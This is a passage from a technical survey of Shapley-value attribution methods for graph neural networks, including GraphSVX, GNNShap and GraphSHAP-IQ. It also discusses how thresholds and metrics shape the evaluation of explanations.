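The fit misses four of the six values even though the scores are exactly right, because no sum of individual scores can reproduce joint effects. The quality of this fit is therefore a poor measure of the scores' accuracy. Duval and Malliaros cite an $R^2$ above 0.90 (1 would be a perfect fit) as evidence that GraphSVX is faithful to the GNN, but a high $R^2$ mainly means that joint effects were small in the sampled coalitions.

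In the regression, each call helps determine every player's score. The regression also works with a sample of coalitions, though the scores are then only estimates. The kernel weight can guide the choice of which coalitions to sample. For 30 players, the weight is distributed as follows.

| Players present | Coalitions of each size | Weight of one coalition | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
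| 1 or 29 | 30 | 0.033 | 26% |
| 2 or 28 | 435 | 0.0012 | 14% |
| 3 or 27 | 4,060 | 0.00009 | 9% |
| 4 to 26 | 27,405 to 155,117,520 | about 0.00001 or less | 51% |

Very small and very large coalitions have the highest individual weights because they isolate a player's effect. A coalition of one shows what a player does alone, and a coalition missing one player shows how the model's output changes without that player. If no joint effect involves more than two players, these coalitions are enough to compute each Shapley value, which is the average of the player's contributions when it joins first and when it joins last. In the example, $b$ contributes 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins last, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

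### GraphSVX

GraphSVX draws two lists of zeros and ones, called masks, one for the target node's features and one for the other nodes. It replaces each feature marked 0 with that feature's dataset average and removes the edges of each node marked 0. It then runs the GNN on the altered graph. After repeating this with many masks, it fits a regression to the outputs to compute the scores.

Cutting edges would also block the influence of distant nodes that no longer have a path to the target, so the method restores one shortest path. In the chain $v - w - u$ from the previous section, the restored path lets $u$'s signal reach the target without $w$, so $u$ scores 1 and $w$ scores 0 instead of 0.5 each.

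The repair leaves open which features the restored node $w$ should send. In the main text of Duval and Malliaros, restored nodes take average features, but in the pseudocode they copy the target's features, which defines a different game. A copy of the target could push the prediction towards the target's class, and neighbours further along the path would get the credit for that push. The repair raised GraphSVX's accuracy by 19% on two synthetic datasets in which distant nodes matter, but made no difference on two others, where most of the relevant nodes are next to the target.

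GraphSVX takes two further steps to reduce the number of calls. It first drops nodes too far away to affect the target and features whose values are close to average. It then samples features and nodes separately, varying the features with every other node isolated and the nodes with every feature present. With 20 features and 20 nodes, separate sampling reduces the number of possible coalitions from about $10^{12}$ to 2 million.

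The separation also changes what the scores mean. Suppose the output is 1 only if the target contains a certain word and a certain neighbour is present. The ordinary Shapley values are 0.5 each. When GraphSVX varies the features, the neighbour is absent and the word has no effect, so the word scores 0 and the neighbour scores 1. Duval and Malliaros report that the explanations were identical in their tests, but they would differ in a model with strong joint effects.

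Even the reduced set is usually too large to evaluate in full, so GraphSVX works within a fixed budget of model calls. It uses nine-tenths of the budget on the smallest and largest coalitions, completing one size before starting the next, and picks the rest at random. This works well if joint effects involve few players, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose a target has ten neighbours, seven of which mention "evolution", and the model outputs 1 if at least four of those seven are present and 0 otherwise. Every coalition of up to three neighbours gives 0, and every coalition with up to three missing gives 1. From these coalitions alone, the regression gives all ten neighbours a score of 0.1. The correct scores are 1/7 for the seven and 0 for the other three. Only the coalitions picked at random can distinguish the two groups.

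Duval and Malliaros prove that their regression gives Shapley values if it uses every coalition, the model is linear and the features are independent. Using every coalition is enough for the regression to give the exact Shapley values of whatever game the model calls define. Linearity and independence are needed only to equate that game, in which absent features take fixed averages, with one based on conditional expectations.

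### SubgraphX

SubgraphX (2021) scores groups of nodes instead of single nodes. It finds these groups with Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the whole graph and removes a node at each branch. When a group is small enough, SubgraphX scores it and uses the score to decide which branches to explore next.

The score is the Shapley value of the group treated as a single player, with the nodes outside it as the other players. In the three-neighbour example, the only other player for the group $\{a,b\}$ is $c$. The group contributes 2 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its score is the average, 1.5. The group $\{a,c\}$ scores 0.5 and $\{b,c\}$ scores 0. If the limit is two neighbours, the search should return $\{a,b\}$.

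In this game, each group's score equals the sum of its members' scores because no joint effect involves all three neighbours. This is not true of every game. If the output were 1 only when all three neighbours were present, each would score 1/3, but any pair would score 1/2 as a group, less than its members' total of 2/3.

SubgraphX is slow because it needs a separate Shapley estimate for every group of nodes its search visits. Akkas and Azad tried it on 15 Cora papers with fewer than 50 edges each. It took more than 6,000 seconds, and they left it out of their comparison.

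### GNNShap and DistShap

GNNShap treats edges as players and first removes those whose messages cannot reach the target node. Each removal halves the number of possible coalitions and leaves the regression one fewer Shapley value to estimate.

Next, GNNShap samples coalitions of every size. The number of samples for each size is in proportion to that size's share of the total kernel weight:

$$k_{s} = k\,\frac{\rho_s}{\sum_{r=1}^{n-1}\rho_r},\qquad \rho_s=\frac{n-1}{s(n-s)},$$

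where $k$ is the total number of samples and $s$ is the number of edges in the coalition. With 30 edges and 25,000 samples, coalitions of size one would get 3,264 samples. There are only 30 of them, so the method passes the surplus on to other sizes. It also adds the complement of every coalition it draws, which saves half of the sampling work.

GraphSVX's sampling rule addresses the weakness in the ten-neighbour example. When Akkas and Azad applied it to edges, they limited its systematic part to coalitions of up to three edges and their complements. These coalitions account for only 49% of the kernel weight with 30 players, and 33% with 159 players, the average for the Cora papers they explained.

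The last step solves the regression directly:

$$\phi=(M^{\top}WM)^{-1}M^{\top}W\hat y.$$

Each row of $M$ is a sampled coalition, with a 1 for every edge that is present. $W$ holds the weights and $\hat y$ the model's outputs. If no edge into the target is present, the output must equal $v(\emptyset)$, so GNNShap doesn't run the model on that sample. This applies to 29% of samples on Cora. GNNShap also joins many coalitions into one large graph of unconnected pieces and runs the GNN on all of them together, which made predictions 78 times faster on Cora.

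Akkas and Azad ran GraphSVX's sampling rule inside their own program to separate the effect of this engineering from that of the rule. The table gives the time for 100 Cora explanations.

| Program | Sampling rule | Samples per node | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSVX | GraphSVX | 1,000 | 908 |
| GNNShap | GraphSVX | 10,000 | 24 |
| GNNShap | GNNShap | 10,000 | 7 |

Most of the speedup came from the engineering. The sampling rules were judged by fidelity, which depends on the game as well as on the accuracy of the estimates. The distance between the estimates and the exact Shapley values was not measured.

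They acknowledge that their sampling does not guarantee accuracy. The risk of error is greatest for well-connected nodes. One author in their co-authorship data had 10,530 edges in the computational graph. With the smallest sample of 10,000 coalitions, the regression had fewer equations than unknown scores, so many different sets of scores would have fitted equally well.

*Scalable GNN Explanations with Distributed Shapley Values* (Akkas, Devarakonda and Azad, 2026) spreads the computation across up to 128 GPUs. Its program, DistShap, copies the computational graph to each GPU, which draws its own coalitions and runs the model on them. The GPUs then solve the regression together in small steps, which avoids exchanging a matrix with $n^2$ entries. DistShap estimates the same scores as GNNShap, but it can use many more samples and handle graphs with millions of edges.

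### Exact values from the limited reach of messages

An exact method can skip most coalitions only if they add no new information. GraphSHAP-IQ, from Muschalik and colleagues, skips coalitions on this basis for models that make one prediction about a whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. After $L$ layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes within $L$ steps. If the model then adds or averages these vectors and applies a linear output layer, its output is a sum of local terms, so a group of nodes can have a joint effect only if it fits inside one node's $L$-step neighbourhood.

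The method has four steps.

1. It lists every group of nodes that fits inside at least one such neighbourhood.
2. It calls the GNN once for each group, with average features for all other nodes.
3. It computes each group's Möbius interaction, the part of the output that needs all of its members: $m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}v(T)$.
4. It divides each interaction equally among the members, $\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i} m(S)/|S|$ (for non-empty $S$).

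In a chain of 30 nodes with a one-layer GNN, every neighbourhood is a run of at most three nodes, and only 116 groups, including the empty one, fit inside such a run. The method therefore needs 116 calls instead of $2^{30}$, about a billion. A real molecule branches and the GNN may have more layers, so the reduction is smaller but still very large. Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 calls for one molecule of 30 atoms.

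The number of calls grows at most linearly with the size of the graph, but exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood, so dense graphs and deep GNNs can still require too many calls. The shortcut also stopped giving exact values when Muschalik and colleagues replaced the linear output layer with a small neural network, because joint effects then appeared between atoms too far apart to share a neighbourhood.

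The method helps much less with a single target node, because the game already covers only one neighbourhood and any group of nodes inside it may have a joint effect. The three-neighbour example would still need all eight calls, and a Cora paper with 46 neighbours in reach would still need $2^{46}$.

### Reporting joint effects

GraphSHAP-IQ can also report Shapley interactions, which give scores to groups as well as to individual nodes. For a pair $i,j$, the basic quantity is the effect of adding both minus their separate effects:

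$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

The pair's score is a weighted average of this quantity over all coalitions $S$ of the other players. In the three-neighbour example, the pair $a$ and $b$ scores +1, $a$ and $c$ scores −1, and $b$ and $c$ scores 0. One common version then subtracts half of each pair's score from each member's individual score, which leaves 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ and $c$. In these scores, as in the breakdown in the previous section, $b$ and $c$ matter only in combination with $a$.

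The user chooses the maximum size of the groups to report. A maximum of one gives the Shapley values, and no maximum gives the full set of Möbius interactions. A molecule of 30 atoms has 435 pairs of atoms and about a billion groups of all sizes, so a complete report would be unreadable unless most of the interactions were zero. Larger groups can still be informative. For a model that detects benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, Muschalik and colleagues found that the largest positive interaction in one molecule was among exactly the six ring atoms. In the mutagenic molecule, the joint effects of a nitrogen atom and its two oxygens contributed more than the nitrogen did by itself.

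### Learning the table of coalition values

*TN-SHAP-G* fits a compact model to a modest sample of coalition values, then computes that model's Shapley values exactly. The model is a tensor network, which stores a huge table as many small linked arrays. It has one array per node, and two arrays are linked if their nodes share an edge. The size of each link limits how much joint behaviour the model can represent across that edge.

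To get scores from the fitted model, the method lets players be partly present. Let $z_i$ be a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that player $i$ is present. The expected output of the three-neighbour game is then

$$\tilde v(z)=z_a+z_az_b-z_az_c.$$

A Shapley value is the slope of this function in one player's direction, averaged as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1:

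$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\tilde v}{\partial z_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

For $b$ the slope is $z_a=t$, which averages to 0.5. For $c$ it is $-t$, which averages to −0.5. For $a$ it is $1+t-t=1$. With $n$ players the slope is a polynomial of degree at most $n-1$, so its values at $n$ points determine the integral exactly. This step needs no additional calls to the GNN.

Any error therefore comes from the fit. *TN-SHAP-G* shows that if the fitted value of every coalition is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, every Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$ of the truth. On mutagenicity graphs of up to 20 nodes, its scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 with the exact values. GraphSVX averaged 0.45, and its results varied widely between graphs. All the methods in that comparison are meant to work on the same game, in which absent nodes are given average features, so the gap should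 mostly reflect GraphSVX's estimation error.

Because the compact model has to be fitted first, one explanation took 198 seconds on average on 20 such graphs, compared with 12 seconds for GraphSHAP-IQ, which is exact. The compact model is better suited to repeated queries about the same graph, and at 50 queries it was faster than GraphSHAP-IQ on 17 of the 20. More importantly, it needs only the GNN's outputs, so it also works for GNNs with non-linear output layers.

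### Changing the model, the value or the computer

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, avoid coalitions altogether. Their framework, APEX, computes Aumann–Shapley values, which extend Shapley's idea to inputs that change continuously. It starts from a baseline input $x'$ and moves every feature in a straight line towards its real value, adding up the effect of each feature along the way:

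$$\phi_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\tau(x-x')\big)\,d\tau.$$

A node's score is the sum of its features' scores. Aumann–Shapley values can differ from Shapley values. For $f(x,y)=xy^2$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are 1/2 each, because neither feature has any effect without the other. The Aumann–Shapley values are 1/3 for $x$ and 2/3 for $y$. In the three-neighbour example, the two methods agree if the baseline is a signal of zero from each neighbour.

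For most neural networks, a computer can only approximate this integral, by sampling points along the line. APEX changes the network so that the integral can be computed exactly. It replaces ReLU with $z+\theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned, and removes every other operation that is not a polynomial. With $L$ blocks, the function inside the integral is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L-1$. A standard integration rule then gives the exact result from $2^{L-1}$ points, or eight for the four-block network that Feng and colleagues tested.

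The restricted network was about as accurate as an ordinary one, scoring less than one percentage point lower on four datasets and slightly higher on the fifth. But APEX cannot explain a GCN already trained with ReLU, so anyone who wants its guarantee has to build the model for it from the start. It also applies only to raw scores, because the softmax that produces probabilities is not a polynomial.

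QGShap, a proposed method for quantum computers, keeps the ordinary Shapley value and is intended to give a quadratic speed-up, which would reduce $2^n$ steps to roughly $2^{n/2}$. The computation would then take about 8 million steps instead of 70 trillion for the average Cora paper, but still about $10^{24}$ steps for a node with 159 edges.

### Does the Shapley value ignore the graph?

All of these methods use Shapley's way of dividing credit or its continuous counterpart. The Shapley formula weights a coalition only by its size, so four connected atoms count as much as four atoms scattered across a molecule, even though a GNN passes messages only along edges. To take the edges into account, GStarX, a 2022 method by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, uses the Hamiache–Navarro value instead.

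This value comes from a series of adjustments to the game. In each round, every connected coalition gains a small fraction $\tau$ of the surplus that it could create with each adjacent node:

$$v'(S)=v(S)+\tau\sum_{j\text{ adjacent to }S}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)-v(\{j\})\big].$$

The value of a disconnected coalition is the sum of the values of its connected pieces. After enough rounds, no joint effects remain, and a node's score is its value on its own. Take three atoms in a row, $p - q - r$, and a model that outputs 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, while the Hamiache–Navarro values are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 because the middle atom gets extra credit for connecting the other two.

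Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that the value function already reflects the graph. The GNN runs message passing on every coalition, so the edges affect the outputs that the formula averages. In the chain $v - w - u$, $w$ gets half the credit under deletion because $u$'s signal cannot reach node $v$ without it. More generally, the result behind GraphSHAP-IQ shows that nodes too far apart to share a neighbourhood have no joint effect for the formula to divide.

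Suppose we change the example so that absent atoms take average features, and the model outputs 1 if $p$ and $r$ have their real features, whatever $q$'s features are. The Shapley values are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The Hamiache–Navarro value treats $p$ and $r$ without $q$ as two separate pieces worth nothing, so it again gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Half of the credit goes to $q$, even though its features don't affect the output. The score therefore no longer faithfully describes how the output depends on the players, although a chemist might still find $q$'s position informative.

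The objection is stronger against games that delete absent nodes, because many of their coalitions are disconnected fragments unlike anything in the training data. A rule that relies on connected coalitions avoids most of these. However, if the players are the direct neighbours of a target that is always present and counts as a link between them, every coalition is connected and the Hamiache–Navarro value equals the Shapley value. *TN-SHAP-G* treats the choice between the Shapley value and the Myerson value, another graph-based rule, as a modelling decision, like the choice of what it means for a node to be absent.

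### Wrong numbers and misleading numbers

A score can have estimation error, meaning that it differs from the true Shapley value of the chosen game, as with the score of 0.1 for all ten neighbours in the "evolution" example. It can also be unfaithful, meaning that it is correct for the game but misrepresents the model. For example, the feature $x_2$ in the previous section had a conditional Shapley value of exactly 1/4, although the model never used it. More samples bring the estimate closer to the game's Shapley value, which reduces estimation error but does not correct unfaithfulness.

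The most reliable test for estimation error is to compare the estimates with exact values on graphs small enough to compute them. On larger graphs, the calculation can be repeated with new random samples to see how much the scores change. This detects noise but not consistent bias. For example, a sampler that never draws mid-sized coalitions would give all ten neighbours a score of 0.1 every time.

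Another check is to predict the values of coalitions that the method has not seen. This suits *TN-SHAP-G*, whose fitted model can represent joint effects. In its experiments, accuracy on unseen coalitions closely tracked the accuracy of the Shapley values. The check is less useful for the linear regression in GraphSVX and GNNShap, which can mispredict many coalition values even when its Shapley values are exact.

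The regression can force the scores to add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ however poor the individual scores are, so checking this sum does not show whether they are accurate. *TN-SHAP-G* reports tiny gaps in the sum for graphs of up to 600 nodes, but the sum depends only on the empty and full coalitions, which the method always includes in its sample. For numerical integration, a gap does reveal an error. Feng and colleagues found that the gap for APEX fell to the level of rounding error with eight points, as their theorem predicts.

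A node too far away to affect the target should get a score of 0. When Duval and Malliaros let GraphSVX score such nodes, those nodes received 8% of the total to be explained. Some of this may be real, because cutting a distant node's edges can change the weights that a GCN gives to messages nearer the target, but the rest must be estimation error.

These checks compare the scores only with the game, so they cannot detect unfaithfulness. Detecting it requires changing the inputs that received credit and running the model again. Changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed leaves the output the same, which shows that the score of 1/4 is unfaithful. On a graph, one can delete a highly scored neighbour or change its features, then rerun the GNN. If the output barely changes, the cause could be either kind of failure or another neighbour that acts as a substitute, so it helps to rule out estimation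 error first.

Agreement with a known pattern in the data is a poor check on estimation error. Duval and Malliaros tested GraphSVX on a synthetic graph with five-node "houses" attached to it, where the expected explanation for a node is the rest of its house. GraphSVX found 99% of the expected nodes with its usual sampling, but only 80% when it sampled nearly every coalition. The fuller version did not separate nodes from features, which may partly explain the difference. But on a second dataset, with rings in place of houses, accuracy rose from 83% with 500 samples to 95% with 1,500, then fell to 88% with 3,000. Increasing the samples from 1,500 to 3,000 should have brought the scores closer to the true Shapley values, but it moved the explanation further from the expected one.

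## From scores to a set of important nodes

Shapley methods give each neighbour or edge a signed score. Most tests need a set of nodes, so that the tester can delete those nodes, keep only them, or compare them with a list of correct answers. The tester therefore needs a rule for turning scores into an explanation set, and the same scores can produce very different test results under different rules.

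### Common rules

Most of these rules come from explanation methods whose scores cannot be negative. Longa and colleagues distinguish soft masks, which give every node or edge a weight from 0 to 1, from hard masks, which allow only 0 and 1. A threshold between 0 and 1 turns a soft mask into a hard one. Shapley values can be negative or greater than 1, so one also has to decide whether to rank nodes by signed or absolute value, and what scale to set the threshold on.

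- Fixed threshold: keep every node that scores at least $t$.
- Top-k: keep the $k$ highest-scoring nodes.
- Top percentage: keep a fixed proportion of the nodes. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, keep the top 25% for every method they compare.
- Relative threshold: keep every node that scores at least some fraction of the highest score. Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025), in *QGShap*, use one tenth when they measure how concise an explanation is.
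- Share of total attribution: add nodes from the top down until they account for a chosen share of the total score.

In the running example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have Shapley values of 1, 0.5 and −0.5.

| Rule | Set from signed scores | Set from absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.75 | $\{a\}$ | $\{a\}$ |
| Threshold 0.25 | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ |
| Top 2 | $\{a,b\}$ | $a$ and either $b$ or $c$ |
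| Top 25%, rounded up | $\{a\}$ | $\{a\}$ |
| At least a tenth of the highest score | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ |
| 80% of total attribution | $\{a\}$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ |

The last rule works poorly with signed scores because positive and negative values cancel. The signed total is 1, so $a$ alone accounts for 100% of it, and $a$ and $b$ together account for 150%. When absent neighbours send the average signal instead of nothing, the three scores add up to 0 and the shares are undefined. With absolute scores, the total is 2 and $a$ accounts for half of it.

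Sparsity measures how small the resulting set is. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), the paper that introduced SubgraphX, computes it as

$$\text{sparsity} = 1-\frac{|E|}{n},$$

where $E$ is the explanation set and $n$ the number of nodes, and averages this over all the explained predictions. The set $\{a\}$ has a sparsity of 0.67, $\{a,b\}$ of 0.33 and $\{a,b,c\}$ of 0. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark of power grids, points out that no size is "good" in itself, which makes methods that return different sizes hard to compare.

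Other papers use "sparsity" in the opposite sense, with lower values for smaller explanations. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) divides each score by the total to get proportions $p_i$ and computes the entropy $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which is $\ln k$ for a set of $k$ equally weighted nodes. This measure needs no threshold, but it requires non-negative scores.

High entropy can also indicate that no sensible threshold exists. Funke and colleagues tested GNNExplainer, which learns a soft mask for each prediction, on the 1,433 word features of Cora. Its masks had an average entropy of 7.27, which is the maximum for that many features ($\ln 1433 = 7.27$), so the scores hardly distinguished one word from another. *BAGEL* (2022) warns that such a uniform mask can still do well on faithfulness tests, because it amounts to presenting the whole input as the explanation.

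### What to do with negative scores

Dropping the negative scores leaves $\{a,b\}$, the neighbours that supported class 1. This hides that $c$ lowered the model's score from 2 to 1, so the explanation makes the evidence for class 1 look stronger than it was. The same thing happens on real graphs. When Akkas and Azad deleted the edges with negative Shapley values on Cora, the model became more confident in its predictions.

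The *GNNShap* paper advises ranking edges by absolute value, since a strongly negative edge also matters to the output. This ranking includes $c$ again, but the set $\{a,b,c\}$ no longer shows that $c$ opposed the prediction. The ranking can also produce a set that supports the wrong class. Here $b$ and $c$ tie for second place, so a top-2 rule may return $\{a,c\}$. With only those two neighbours present, the model's score is 0 and it predicts class 0.

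Ranking by absolute value can do harm when the scores are used to remove edges from a graph. In a later experiment, Akkas and Azad (2025, *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference*) averaged each edge's scores over all the target nodes it could affect and deleted the lowest-ranked edges. With signed scores, they could remove 80% of Cora's edges and lose less than 2% in accuracy. Accuracy fell considerably faster when they ranked by absolute value, because edges that pushed predictions the wrong way stayed in the graph.

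This result is consistent with the earlier advice because pruning and explaining have different aims. Someone pruning a graph wants to keep the edges that help, while someone asking what a prediction depended on also needs to know which edges hurt. For one Cora paper, removing the edge with the largest effect improved the prediction, and a signed top-k rule would not have selected that edge.

The simplest remedy is to report two sets, here $\{a,b\}$ for class 1 and $\{c\}$ against it. If a test accepts only one set, it should use absolute scores to find what influenced the output, or signed scores to find what supported the predicted class. On Cora, which has seven subjects, a negative score also doesn't show which of the other six the neighbour supports.

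### Three neighbours or three hundred

Suppose a target node's neighbours contribute equally and together raise a predicted probability by 0.6. By the efficiency axiom, their scores sum to 0.6, so each neighbour scores 0.2 if there are three and 0.002 if there are 300. A threshold of 0.05 keeps all the neighbours in the first case and none in the second, although they matter equally as a group in both.

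In real graphs, the targets that Akkas and Azad explained had from 5 to 298 edges on Cora and from 6 to 7,043 on a network of Facebook pages. A top-10 rule keeps every edge of the smallest Cora target, 3% of the edges of the largest, and about 0.1% of those of the largest Facebook target. A top-25% rule returns 1,761 edges for that Facebook target, too many for anyone to read. Funke and colleagues warn that such differences in size can bias an evaluation.

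A cutoff based on a share of total attribution adapts to the size of the neighbourhood, but it can include many minor nodes. If one neighbour has half the attribution and 299 others split the rest equally, reaching 80% takes 181 neighbours. Estimation error makes this worse when the total is computed from absolute scores. If those 299 neighbours have true scores of 0 but their estimates are off by 0.001 on average, they add about 0.3 to the total.

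Dividing each target's scores by the largest absolute score puts different targets on one scale and preserves signs and zeros, but it discards the size of the effect. Suppose a model relies almost entirely on the target's own words, and the target's three neighbours score 0.002, 0.001 and −0.001. Normalised, these scores become 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the same as in the running example. A reader who sees only the normalised scores would think the neighbours mattered.

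Rescaling the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 causes a further problem. In the running example, $c$ moves from −0.5 to 0 and $b$ from 0.5 to 0.67. A fourth neighbour that had no effect on the output would move from 0 to 0.33, so it would pass a low threshold, while $c$, which did affect the output, would fail.

Funke and colleagues showed how much the conversion matters by applying three rules to the same GNNExplainer masks. They measured how often a GCN on Cora kept its prediction when random values replaced everything outside the explanation. The rate was 0.72 for the top 30% of each mask and 0.86 for the top 50%. The third rule rescaled the masks to run from 0 to 1 and kept everything above 0.01, which was nearly the whole input. Its rate was 0.98, slightly above the 0.97 for the stricter version of their own method, Zorro.

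### Comparing a set with a reference

Once there is an explanation set $E$, a test can compare it with a reference set $R$, the nodes that the test treats as correct. The usual measures are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|E\cap R|}{|E|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|E\cap R|}{|R|},\qquad \text{Jaccard}=\frac{|E\cap R|}{|E\cup R|}.$$

Precision is the fraction of the chosen nodes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the correct nodes that the explanation includes. The Jaccard overlap penalises both wrongly chosen nodes and missed ones. Some papers also report accuracy, the fraction of all nodes that the explanation correctly includes or leaves out.

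Suppose the reference set for the running example is $\{a,b\}$.

| Explanation set | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| $\{a,b\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{a,b,c\}$ | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| none | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The scores behind the first three sets are identical, so the differences between them come entirely from the threshold and the treatment of signs.

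The number of nodes in an explanation can limit its score. Two nodes can have a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.4 with a five-node reference set. Jena and colleagues report exactly 0.40 for two Shapley methods on eight-node graphs that contain a five-node pattern. They used a sparsity of 0.75, which left two nodes, so 0.40 was the highest possible score even though it looks mediocre.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the threshold by judging the whole ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reference node has a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen other node, with ties counting as half:

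$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|R|\,(n-|R|)}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\notin R}\Big(\mathbb{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\mathbb{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big).$$

For the reference set $\{a,b\}$, the signed scores give an AUROC of 1 and the absolute scores give 0.75, because $b$ and $c$ tie in absolute value. For the reference set $\{a,c\}$, the signed scores would give 0.5 and the absolute scores 0.75. AUROC therefore removes the need to choose a threshold, but we still have to choose between signed and absolute scores, and which gives the higher AUROC depends on the reference set.

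AUROC is undefined if the reference set is empty or contains every node. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) encounters this problem with molecules. If a model has to detect boron and a molecule contains none, no atom deserves special credit, yet a top-k rule still selects $k$ atoms. The paper tests these cases separately by checking that no atom's score is an outlier. A Shapley sampling method passed this check 47% of the time on average, and had an AUROC of 0.71 on molecules with a relevant pattern. The check assumes that an accurate model treats all the atoms in a boron-free molecule alike, and an outlier could be faithful if the model does not.

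### What random and empty explanations score

The base rate is the proportion of nodes that are in the reference set, $|R|/n$. It determines the expected precision of a random guess. The table shows three explanations that ignore the model, for a target with 100 neighbours.

| Explanation | Nodes in reference set | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random neighbours | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
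| 25 random neighbours | 75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| All neighbours | 5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All neighbours | 75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 5 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| None | 75 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In a graph of 100 nodes, a precision of 0.75 would be an excellent result with 5 reference nodes and no better than chance with 75. Base rates vary this much in practice. Relevant atoms make up 4% of the molecule in the boron task of Proszewska and colleagues and 64% in a ring-counting task. If the reference set consists of neighbours with the target's label, homophily makes the base rate high.

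A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate, which makes results easier to compare. But when reference nodes are rare, a ranking can have a high AUROC and still give a poor shortlist. Suppose 3 of 300 neighbours are in the reference set and all three rank just behind 15 others. The AUROC is 0.95 even though none of the three is in the top ten.

When a prediction has several acceptable explanations, Agarwal and colleagues compute the Jaccard overlap with each and report the highest. This avoids penalising a method for finding a different valid answer, but it gives a random set several chances to match, so the random baseline has to go through the same procedure.

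### The Zorro comparison

Funke and colleagues' test on a synthetic graph shows how base rates and set sizes affect a published result. The graph has five-node "houses" like those in the GraphSVX test, but in two communities. A three-layer GCN predicts each node's community and its position in the structure. For a node in a house, the reference set is the whole house.

| Explanation method | Precision | Accuracy |
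|---|---|---|
| Zorro, looser setting | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Zorro, stricter setting | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gradient times input | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Gradient | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| SubgraphX | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Empty explanation | 0.00 | 0.84 |

The empty explanation reached an accuracy of 0.84 because, on average, 84% of the nodes in the computational graph lie outside the house. It beat GNNExplainer, which got two of its five nodes right. Five random nodes would have an accuracy of about 0.73, which is also lower than that of the empty explanation. The precision of an empty set is undefined, but Funke and colleagues record it as 0. They present the empty explanation's high accuracy as a warning against relying on accuracy alone.

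The methods with soft masks also had an advantage: Funke and colleagues cut their rankings at five nodes, the exact size of the correct answer. Precision then equals recall, and accuracy follows from precision and the base rate $r$:

$$\text{accuracy}=1-2r(1-\text{precision}).$$

With $r=0.16$ and GNNExplainer's precision of 0.40, this gives 0.81, the figure in the table. For these methods, accuracy adds no information.

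Zorro had to determine the size of its node set. It adds nodes and features one at a time until randomizing the rest rarely changes the prediction. At the looser setting, its node sets had an average entropy of 0.65, equivalent to about two nodes. An accuracy of 0.90 is also consistent with a set that misses roughly three of the five house nodes, which would put its recall near 0.4, compared with 0.87 for the gradient method. Funke and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the size raised the gradient methods' accuracy. Zorro's small sets probably raised its precision, because it could stop after adding the nodes most likely to be correct. A fairer comparison would cut every ranking at both two and five nodes.

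Even if the sizes matched perfectly, this would not test faithfulness. The gradient method had a precision of 0.94 before training, when the GCN classified no house node correctly, and 0.87 after training. The method could find the house before the model had learned anything about houses, probably because each node is close to the rest of its house in the graph.

Other synthetic benchmarks have the same weakness. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) included baselines that don't use the GNN. One was personalised PageRank, which scores edges by how often a random walk would cross them if it kept returning to the target. It performed best on the synthetic benchmarks in the study. If a method does no better than PageRank on such a benchmark, its result does not show that its scores reflect the model.

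### Fixing the rule in advance

Choosing the threshold after seeing the reference set inflates the measured overlap, even for random scores. For example, if three neighbours are ranked at random and two of them are in the reference set, a top-2 rule fixed beforehand gives an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Picking the best threshold for each ranking raises this to 0.78. The threshold should therefore be based on the purpose of the explanation or chosen on separate nodes that are not used in the final test.

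To display explanations, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* sets a threshold at a gap between high and low values in a histogram of the scores. This is reasonable for a picture, but some models gave almost all edges similar scores, which left no clear gap. In a test, a rule such as "cut at the largest gap" also needs to be chosen beforehand.

Moving the threshold shows how much the results depend on it. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) shifted its thresholds by 0.1 in each direction and found no statistically significant changes, but in one case lowering the threshold cut average accuracy by a fifth, from 0.331 to 0.264. With ten data splits and a standard deviation of 0.121 at the original threshold, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

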